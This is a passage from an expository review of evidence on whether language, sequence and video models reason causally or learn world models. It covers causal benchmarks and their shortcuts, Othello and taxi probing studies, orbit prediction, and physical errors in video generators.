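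There is some evidence that general world models improve with scale. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a single model for text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes that performs better with more training computation. But the model mainly generates and reconstructs scenes, so its predictions about actions may not improve at the same rate. LeCun's programme also relies on scale. Assran and colleagues raised V-JEPA 2's average accuracy at recognising actions and objects by 4 percentage points by using more data, a larger network, longer training and higher-resolution video.

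Scale cannot replace missing information, as in the example of the two lamps, and neither can architecture. A network with one of the wiring plans built in will be right only if its designers chose the correct one. Richens and Everitt's theorem also does not favor a particular architecture, because it requires a robust agent to have learned a causal model but does not specify the model's form.

A fair comparison would hold fixed the training data, including any records of actions, and the computation used in training and for each decision. Many comparisons change several of these at once. Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator with a different design, more parameters and more training video. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup correctly in 80% of trials and Cosmos in none. V-JEPA 2-AC also considered ten times as many candidate movements and took 16 seconds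 per action instead of 4 minutes, so each candidate took about 1/150 of the time. That speed is an advantage for a robot, but the comparison does not show which model would choose better from the same number of candidates. The review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a more systematic comparison, in which planning benefited from combining information about actions with prediction of summaries.

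The general model should also receive any causal information that designers build into the model it is compared with. If one agent has a causal graph of a shop's services, the other should have the same links in clear written form. A third agent with a deliberately wrong graph would show whether the gain comes from correct causal information or just from a more organised prompt. The test should include interventions that none of the agents were trained on, because a model can do well on familiar actions by reproducing past outcomes.

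## Whether language models reason from causal premises or recall answers

Suppose a model reads about Ana and correctly answers that paying her to wear shorts won't sell more ice cream. It may have used the adjustment formula, or it may have learned from its training text that clothes don't make people buy ice cream, or that the right answer to questions worded like this one is usually "no". It would get the same test score in each case. The difference matters to anyone using a model on a problem whose answer nobody has published, and it is the subject of the causal parrots thesis.

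Test designers have tried to rule out recall by naming variables with letters or describing imaginary worlds. Two benchmarks from 2023, Corr2Cause and CLadder, are the best-known examples.

### Two benchmarks from 2023

A simple question in the style of Corr2Cause would be: "A system contains only A, B and C. A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. Does A directly cause C?" The answer is yes, assuming faithfulness. If C caused A or B, then A and B would correlate too, so A and B must both cause C. The same reasoning applied to rain, the sprinkler and wet grass, but here the variables are only letters, so a model can't answer by recalling facts about them.

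Early models such as LLaMA-7B (2023) did badly, and newer open models are not much better without special training. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five of these newer models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The models scored between 22 and 35 out of 100, apparently on F1. However, GLM-5.1 did far better when Roy and Parbhoo's program made it check explicit candidate graphs, so a low score may partly reflect an unsystematic search.

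CLadder covers all three levels of the ladder of causation. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains, each question starts from a causal graph of yes-or-no variables and a query about it. A program calculates the correct answer, and a template turns the graph and the query into a story. A simple question in this style would be:

"Imagine a world in which coffee has a direct effect on alertness, and nothing else affects either. Of people who drink no coffee, 40% are alert. Of people who drink coffee, 70% are alert. Will drinking coffee increase the chance of being alert?"

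All answers are yes or no, so guessing gets about half of them right. GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 62.0% in the original 2023 results, as quoted in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026).

### Shortcuts in CLadder

Scores have since risen above 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's public generator to write 9,866 new questions, which no model could have memorised word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 92% and 95% when they reasoned at length before answering, and between 76% and 84% when they did not.

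The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees. Its inputs were surface features of each question, such as its length, the first two probabilities in it and whether it contained the word "increase", and none of these features described the causal graph. The random forest still answered 87% of questions correctly, more than any language model without reasoning.

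The coffee question shows how this is possible, since one can answer it by checking that 70 is more than 40 and that the question asks about an increase. Clarke and colleagues found that this comparison gives nearly perfect results on two of CLadder's ten types of question, even when a question contains up to seven probabilities. Another type concerns collider bias, a correlation that appears between two independent causes when we look only at cases where their common effect occurs. If a firm hires people for talent or for hard work, the two may correlate negatively among its staff although neither affects the other. In CLadder, the correct answer to every collider-bias question depends only on whether the question asks if one variable "affects" or "does not affect" the other.

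Language models can learn such patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, which had probably never seen CLadder, on its published questions. With 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80% on the new questions, and with 16,000 they scored above 94%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion, which would be surprising if they were learning to reason. Copies of CLadder are widespread online, so newer models may well have trained on it.

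Dai and colleagues provide separate evidence that a CLadder score can rise without a general improvement. When they trained Qwen3-4B on data that other researchers had built from CLadder, its CLadder score rose from 71% to 82%, but its score on counterfactual questions about computer code fell from 59% to 32%. They also checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found that 8 had missing information, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. If 16% of all questions were faulty and a perfect reasoner could only guess at those, it would score about 92%, slightly below GPT-5.5's score. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, and some ambiguous questions may have an obvious intended reading.

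Clarke and colleagues conclude that exposure to CLadder's patterns is the most likely explanation for the high scores. Their results do show that a model could score well this way. But if the strongest models relied mainly on these patterns, they should do best where the patterns are easiest to use, and the scores for individual question types don't fit that well:

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
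|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 59% | 95% | 70% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 49% | 89% | 94% | 93% |

Collider bias has the simplest shortcut, yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol often missed it. Deterministic counterfactuals are small logical puzzles like Pearl's firing squad. The random forest did no better than chance on them, while the reasoning models got about nine in ten right. GPT-5.5 scored only 70% on these puzzles without reasoning, so working through the steps seems to have made a large difference. These results are the study's best evidence that the models infer some of their answers, although the models may have learned patterns that the random forest's features don't capture.

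An experiment with smaller models supports the same conclusion. The models that Lu and colleagues trained to reason did worse than direct-answer models on the researchers' own counterfactual questions, but significantly better on CLadder's simpler, deterministic ones.

High scores on questions about average treatment effects are much less informative. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models that had probably not seen CLadder, got 88% of these questions right but was close to chance on most other types, so it may simply have compared two numbers.

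### Answering with information missing

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions, each of which begins with background conditions and a description of the causal graph. Removing either or both of these lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the first probability, the second or all of them lowered accuracy further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers argue that if a model were doing formal causal reasoning, its accuracy should have dropped to chance once the answer could no longer be calculated.

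Removing the graph may have had little effect for other reasons. The new questions used ordinary words, so a model could often guess the graph from the variables' names. Most people told about smoking, tar and lung cancer would draw the same arrows without instructions. About a quarter of the new questions didn't need a graph, because they asked only how likely something is overall or whether two things correlate, and the stated probabilities are enough to answer that. In some other questions, the form of the probabilities reveals the graph. For example, a question that lists ice cream purchases separately for each combination of weather and clothing, and then says how often the sun shines, strongly suggests adjusting for the weather.

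A good reasoner shouldn't necessarily drop to chance without the probabilities either. Suppose a question asks which of two probabilities is higher, and both were drawn at random between 0 and 1. If one is missing and the other is 90%, "the visible one" is right nine times in ten. Averaged over all possible values, the best guess is right

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> max(p, 1 − p) dp = 75%

of the time. CLadder's probabilities follow a different distribution, so this isn't a prediction of any model's score, but it shows why 50% is the wrong benchmark when one number remains.

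Even with every probability deleted, a model can still guess the answer from the story. Clarke and colleagues found in the generator's code that the effects in a given story usually have a fixed direction, so the story alone often indicates the answer. A model might have learned those directions from CLadder itself or might be using common sense, and these deletions can't show which. Deleting the graph from questions with invented words would be a better test. CLadder's original release includes such questions, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94% on them with the graph in place. It also scored 95% on questions whose causal relations contradict common sense. Both results are evidence against recall of facts about the world, but they don't count against the use of patterns learned from the generator.

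In their final test, which is harder to explain away, the researchers deleted one token at a time from questions to GPT-5.2 and asked each version 100 times. On one question, the model was always right, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" made it almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%. Someone who had calculated the answer would not be affected by such changes. However, the researchers tested this only on questions about overall probabilities, and they appear to have used GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode.

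### Conflicting results on CounterBench

Models that had learned only CLadder's patterns should fail on a similar test from another source. Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, a set of 1,200 yes-or-no counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every GPT model they tried scored between 48.6% (GPT-3.5) and 52.2% (GPT-4o). GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which had the best overall score on CLadder, got 50.3%.

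It would be odd for a model from 2023 and a reasoning model from 2026 to be equally bad, and other researchers found much higher scores. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report between 77% and 86% for six frontier models. Dai and colleagues tested two of the same open models as Clarke and colleagues:

| Model | CounterBench score in Clarke and colleagues | Score elsewhere |
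|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 50.4% | 58.2% (Dai and colleagues) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 50.4% | 68.3% (Dai and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9%, or 50.3% with reasoning | 83.6% (Wang and colleagues) |

The difference for GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error with 1,200 questions is about 3 points. Scrambled labels are an unlikely cause, because the random forest that Clarke and colleagues had trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench. That leaves the prompt, the way they read the models' answers, or a difference between versions of the benchmark. They asked the commercial models for one-word answers, which could hurt a model that needs to write out its steps but shouldn't have the same effect on one that reasons before it answers. Until somebody finds the cause, the low scores are poor evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over.

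The high scores don't show whether the models reason from causal premises either. If a random forest can get 79% without using the causal graph, then a language model's 84% may also depend heavily on surface patterns. CounterBench seems to allow some of the same shortcuts as CLadder.

### Reasoning from a passage

METER, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built from short passages, tests something closer to ordinary reading. People and larger models scored as follows, without worked examples:

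| | Stated causes and effects | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reasoning) | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking (reasoning) | 90.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 89.6% | 75.1% | 64.5% |

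Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust at the higher levels. These models do score higher there, but most of them also score higher on stated causes. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both lose about 21 points from stated causes to counterfactuals, while people lose only 5. The Qwen3-Next pair is the only one that shows a clear difference, as the reasoning version loses 20 points and the other loses 25. This is also the fairest comparison, since the two versions are the same size and from the same family.

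The models' mistakes suggest that they fill in what usually happens instead of working from the passage, so prior knowledge can interfere with inference as well as substitute for it. When Gemini 3 Flash misidentified a stated cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail from the passage. On counterfactuals, half its errors were statements with no basis in the passage. Marking the relevant sentences in the prompt raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the level.

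The gap between models and people may partly result from how Li and colleagues limited recall. They kept only cause-effect pairs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen3 model had all labelled unrelated when not shown the passage, so the test favours cases in which a model's answer without the passage would be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the questions and answers, although people edited them and discarded poor ones.

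### Open-ended what-if questions

WhatIfBench, from Wang and colleagues, has 220 questions that have no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. GPT-5.4 breaks each response into claims and assesses whether the response supports the causal links between them. It also scores the response against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and explaining the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of these two assessments. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 was last with 52.0.

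The most common problem in weak responses was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect, which the judge found in 49% to 70% of them, depending on the model. Many also drifted away from the premise (14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and 30% to 39% of the other models').

These scores are difficult to interpret. Human ratings mostly agreed with the automatic judge's, but nobody reports how well people would answer the questions themselves, and a thoughtful historian writing a few paragraphs might leave out steps too. The causal-link part of the score measures whether a response makes its argument clear, not whether the argument is true. The questions come from sites such as Quora and *xkcd What If*, where people had already discussed many of them, so a good response could be a summary of those discussions. Researchers can use WhatIfBench to find out how explanations go wrong,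 but not whether a model worked out a good one for itself.

### Changing a question and changing it back

Another way to control for memory is to alter a problem that a model may have seen before. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called double counterfactual consistency. Suppose Ana buys three ice creams at $2 each. The model first calculates the total, $6. It then calculates what the total would have been at $5 each, which is $15, and finally changes the price back to $2 and recalculates. The model passes if its last answer matches its first, so graders don't need to know the correct answer to the altered question.

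The researchers tried this with small open models on mathematics and programming problems. On GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics questions, most models were right more often than they were consistent, and the researchers suspect the models had memorised some of the answers. On CruxEval, which asks about the inputs and outputs of short programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy.

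A model can pass without much causal reasoning, however. A model that always answered "7" would be perfectly consistent. A model could also get the imagined price wrong and then copy its first answer, which is still visible when it writes the last one. Lin and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest asking the questions separately when it matters. Failing is more informative, although a model can also fail because of an arithmetic mistake, which each extra step makes more likely. The method therefore works better as a warning sign than as a measure of causal reasoning.

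### Separating inference from recall

Pairs of questions that differ in only one respect are more useful. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) builds such pairs from computer code. For example, a program might add a hidden number to its input and turn 3 into 8. To answer the counterfactual question of what it would have returned for 4, a model must first infer that the hidden number is 5. The matching intervention question provides the hidden number. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on the intervention questions about code but got fewer than half of the counterfactual ones right. Since both versions use the same program, remembered facts can't explain the gap. The models could evidently follow a change through the code but often failed to work backwards to the hidden value.

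These are 2025 models, and training can improve this ability. Dai and colleagues generated 66,603 questions with exact answers from random causal graphs, and wrote the questions as formulas, code and stories. After fine-tuning on them, Qwen3-8B rose from 60% to 80% on the *Executable Counterfactuals* test and from 33.0 to 42.5 on Corr2Cause. Neither test came from the generator used for training, so improvement on two such different tests is hard to attribute to that generator's quirks, unlike the gains from training on CLadder.

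Their randomly generated questions about interventions and counterfactuals also did not always test the intended reasoning. Before they corrected for this, a simpler, lower-level calculation gave the right answer to 58% of them. Without further training, Qwen3-8B got 49% of average treatment effect questions right when it could treat an observed difference as the effect of an intervention, and 18% when it could not. Arithmetic probably explains part of its difficulty, since it got only 23% right when asked for a difference in observed probabilities, which involves no intervention.

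A better experiment would keep the arithmetic and the wording almost fixed and change only the causal graph. Ana's diary can supply the numbers, with nonsense words in place of sun (wug), shorts (zib) and ice cream (dax). The question is how much forcing zib, instead of preventing it, would raise the probability of dax:

| What the model is told | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Wug affects zib and dax | 0 percentage points |
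| Zib affects wug, and wug affects dax | 46 percentage points |
| No causal graph | The data do not determine it |

All versions come with the same table of 2,000 days, which fits either graph. A model that ignores the graph will give the same answer each time and be right at most once. A model can't infer missing arrows from the names, and guessing rarely succeeds because the answer is a number.

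The test would need many such sets, with graphs of different shapes and sizes. The designers should keep the generator private, as Clarke and colleagues recommend, so that models can't train on its output, and should also report how well a random forest does. They should pose questions as stories and code as well as formulas, because Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Dai and colleagues' questions fell from 35% with formulas to 20% with stories and 16% with code. People should answer the same questions, so that a model's low score can be compared with theirs.

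## Whether models trained to predict sequences recover the rules behind the data

It is hard to check whether a language model has learned the process that produced the text of the web, because nobody knows exactly what that process is. Researchers have so far addressed this by training smaller models on sequences from worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a street map and simulated planets. These models receive only lists of moves, turns or positions. If accurate prediction requires learning the process behind the data, the models that predict accurately should have learned it.

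### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves shows which squares hold discs but not the discs' current colours, so working out which moves are legal requires keeping track of the colour changes.

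In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, was given neither the rules nor the board. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions from new games. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02% on games outside its training data.

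To test whether the network tracks the board, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that infers a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The best were wrong on 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong on about a quarter.

These probes were small nonlinear networks, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probe, rather than the model, might have computed the board. The comparison with an untrained network counts against this, and later work gives better evidence. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, also recovers the board if its labels are "mine" and "yours" relative to the player about to move. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), such a probe is right on 98.6% of squares, compared with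 about 80% for a linear guess based on where discs were placed, ignoring flips. With "black" and "white" as labels, the probe does no better than that guess. The relative labels suit this network because Othello has the same rules for both players and the network predicts moves for both.

### Reading and editing a representation

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses this information to predict moves. The list of past moves affects both the activations and the predictions, so it is a possible confounder. The board that the probe recovers could match the predicted moves even if the network calculated the board but did not use it.

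Li and colleagues tested this by running Othello-GPT on a partial game and changing its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, while keeping the list of moves the same. Later layers partly restored the original colour, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer up to the last. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

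On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned from its training games which moves are legal on those boards, so it must have been applying something like the rules to the edited board.

Reading a representation gives evidence of association, the first rung of the ladder of causation, and editing it gives evidence from intervention, the second. But an edit is convincing only if it changes the predictions by changing the represented board. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeated the experiment on models trained with several versions of the rules, warns that editing every layer may change too much. It also found that a probe for one version of the game could be used to edit the board in another almost as well as that version's own probe, which suggests that the versions share one representation of the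 board.

Some models may encode a board state that a probe can read but that has little effect on the moves they predict. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested models on sequences designed to make them predict illegal moves. The board state recovered by a probe was more accurate than the models' moves, and training a model together with a board probe barely reduced its illegal moves. The paper infers that the link between the board state and the predictions is weak.

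### The taxi study

Checking whether a model makes legal moves can also be a poor test of what it has learned. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this example to argue for stricter tests.

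Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each listing a start, a destination and the compass direction of every move. One model was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks. Both predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and the shortest-route model found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when the researchers replaced 1% of that model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk model was affected much less, with 97% of its routes valid when half its turns were replaced and 74% when three quarters were.

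Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes, adding false streets only when they could not fit a route otherwise. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others passed over nearby streets like flyovers. When they instead added random errors to routes from the true map, at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much more realistic. They concluded that their models were very far from recovering the true street map.

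Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model after all. They could read the taxi's position from the model's internal representations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the representation of its current intersection with that of another, from which the destination lay in a different direction. The model then chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection in 93% of 200 cases, and it never did so without the edit.

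They explain the bad routes by the model losing track of where the taxi is. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections using only 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for a similar one can be stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has already travelled a long way but is still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test.

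Strengthening the taxi model's signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of routes without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a test with forced detours, success rose only from 63% to 72%, so errors in tracking location may not be the model's only problem. In about a quarter of the model's illegal turns, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, but interference from the signals for other intersections caused the mistake. This weakens the argument in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, because it shows that a model can make an illegal move while a probe reads its position correctly, even though that position normally controls its moves.

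### The inductive bias probe

Even a model that uses the right state for its training task may not use it to learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed a test of this called the inductive bias probe. Any learner that generalises from a few examples has to favour some patterns over others, and these preferences are its inductive bias. Despite its name, the method doesn't read activations. For Othello, it works as follows:

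1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all games that reach the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled games.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other games.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with new random labels.

The researchers then calculate two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

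Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that predicted 1 for every input would respect state perfectly but would not distinguish between states.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment tests whether a transformer would resemble Kepler or Newton. Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also answers questions about things other than planetary orbits. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stayed where it was.

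For planets, the state consists of masses, velocities and positions. The inductive bias probe compares the model with an "oracle", a simple program that receives this state directly. The model's fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

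F = G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r²,

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the predictions were poor after training on 1% of the true forces. The researchers then used a larger set of simulated systems and searched for a formula to fit the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m<sub>1</sub>). The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

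Such a search will return some formula for almost any set of numbers, so the strange formulas don't mean that the transformer calculates cosines. The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses, while the transformer had only two example forces from each test system. A planet's path around a much heavier sun doesn't reveal the planet's mass, since a planet 100 times heavier would follow the same path but feel 100 times the force.

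But missing masses can't explain the poor results for our own solar system. There the researchers scaled each planet's largest force to 1, so the right answer depended only on the planet's position relative to the sun. In another check, the search still returned a wrong law for pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal those masses.

A smaller experiment tested three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the rest, and most of their predictions were poor, although Newton's law of gravitation was enough to calculate the missing values. In the published example, multiplying either of the first two given numbers by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212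 by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing number. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The experiment used only five solar systems and the models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Kepler's method and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way Vafa and colleagues represented positions caused much of the failure. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the trained model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents distances inaccurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

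Liu and colleagues instead gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that its errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they could read the force better than the dimensions, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999.

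Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's velocity, and gravity then determines how the velocity changes. If **x** is the position relative to the sun, M the sun's mass and Δt a short time step, then approximately

**x**<sub>next</sub> = 2**x**<sub>now</sub> − **x**<sub>previous</sub> − GM(Δt)² **x**<sub>now</sub> / r³.

GM was always 1 in this experiment, but the sun's mass varied in Vafa and colleagues' simulations, so a network would have needed at least a third position to infer the mass. Liu and colleagues also chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which they couldn't have done for an unknown law. Their evidence comes from reading activations, so it does not establish that the network uses the force it represents.

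The networks with a long memory also predicted better, because they fitted an ellipse to many points, which made them less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour, in this case, Kepler's method, which describes the orbits compactly but does not explain them.

### Enough of the state for the task

The evidence from Othello is easier to reconcile with this if we separate what a model needs for its training task from what we want it to learn. Predicting legal moves requires the colours of many discs, but rarely all of them. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output whole boards. It often produced a board that had some discs wrong but the same legal moves as the real one, so it had recovered "enough of" the board to predict those moves. In the inductive bias probe, the transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves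 and 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves.

Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations. They consider this useful because confusing two such intersections does not lead to an illegal turn.

A model that scores low on the inductive bias probe may still represent the board. The pretrained Othello transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining didn't help by this measure. But activations can contain the order of past moves as well as the board, and a model fine-tuned on 100 examples may rely on that order instead. In the same study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both transformers to say which colour had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time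 and the untrained one 75.4%, so something the first had learned from predicting moves helped it answer a new question about the board.

These results are consistent with the theorem that an agent competent at many multi-step goals must contain a world model, because these networks learned only one task.

### Training data, scale and objective

Beckmann and colleagues compared taxi models that differed in their training data, size and objective:

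| Training | Intersections read reliably | Streets recovered | Routes without illegal turns | Success with forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
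| Random walks, smaller model, extra objective | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The data made by far the largest difference. The models trained on shortest routes lacked a good map, so the 2024 conclusion still holds for them. Quantity may be part of the reason, since there were 91 million random walks and only 2.9 million shortest routes. But the second model in the table, which had 31 million routes and many more parameters than the first, was hardly better.

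A more likely reason is that random walks resemble a randomised experiment. A taxi on the shortest route almost never turns away from its destination, so the records don't show where such a turn leads. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A model trained on random games continued almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately, but the championship model also had far fewer games to learn from.

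The taxi models did not improve with size. The smaller random-walk model made fewer illegal turns than the larger one, although its map was no better overall. More data helped Liu and colleagues' networks learn which coordinates are close together, but with diminishing returns. Using fewer bins helped much more.

The extra objective in the last row comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). This objective trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which rewards it for representing how each move changes the situation. In the taxi models, this clearly improved the map but made little difference to the routes.

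The training objective mattered far more in another artificial world. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) tested whether small transformers could infer the reverse of a transition they had seen. For example, a model that had learned that going east from A leads to B would have to infer that going west from B leads to A. Models trained to predict the next state learned every transition in their data but got fewer than 1% of the unseen reverse transitions right. Larger models, larger worlds and longer training did not help. When the same model was trained on the same paths with a compositional objective, which teaches a model to combine transitions, it got 97% right.

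## Whether vision and video models represent physical cause and effect

Suppose an image classifier learns from 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. Grass surrounds 475 of the cows, and sand surrounds 475 of the camels. A network that uses only the ground gets 95% of the labels right. If many of the animals are small or half hidden, a network that uses only their shape might get 90%. Training to reduce errors therefore favors using the ground, and the classifier may later label a cow on a beach as a camel. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is a form of causal confusion, like that of a driving model that learns to brake when the dashboard brake light is on.

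Rechecking the labels does not help, because they were right. Developers can rebalance the data by showing the network each of the 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass 19 times, so that the ground no longer predicts the animal. But a large network may memorise those 50 animals. New photographs work better, yet people can only balance the features they have thought of. If the cows wear ear tags, or photographers stand further away from camels, the network can still use that difference as a shortcut.

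Video generators make similar errors. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) gave the generator Lumiere a clip of balls colliding on a red pool table. The table turned green as soon as Lumiere began continuing the clip, presumably because most pool tables are green.

Written reports often state what somebody did, and sometimes what would have happened otherwise, but videos usually only show events in order. In most videos of people walking on frozen lakes, for example, the ice holds because people walk on it when they know it is thick. The camera can't capture that thickness, so a model trained on these videos could learn that stepping onto ice is safe.

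This problem is small for much of everyday physics, because the camera shows where objects are and how fast they move, and people drop cups and phones for reasons that have nothing to do with gravity. Otherwise, the arguments for and against passive training are the same as for text. The survey *World Models* (2026) still treats whether passively observed video is enough as an open question.

### Familiar, recombined and new conditions

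Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using a simulated two-dimensional world whose physical laws they knew. They trained video generators from scratch on simple events, such as a ball moving at constant speed or two balls colliding. Each generator received the first three frames of a video and had to produce the rest.

Larger models and more training data improved predictions when speeds and sizes were within the training range. For the ball moving at constant speed, the average error in speed fell from 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a larger one trained on 3 million. Measuring the speed in a true video gives an error of 0.010, so the larger model was almost perfect. When speeds or sizes were outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, and neither more data nor more parameters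 reliably reduced it.

In a third test, Kang and colleagues recombined familiar objects. They used eight kinds, such as jars, bars and balls, and put four kinds in each scene, which gives 70 possible combinations. A model trained on 6 combinations produced physically implausible videos for 67% of scenes with unfamiliar combinations. The share fell to 18% with 30 combinations and to 10% with 60. They conclude that developers should add variety rather than just more video. That may be right, but each added combination also added 100,000 videos, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

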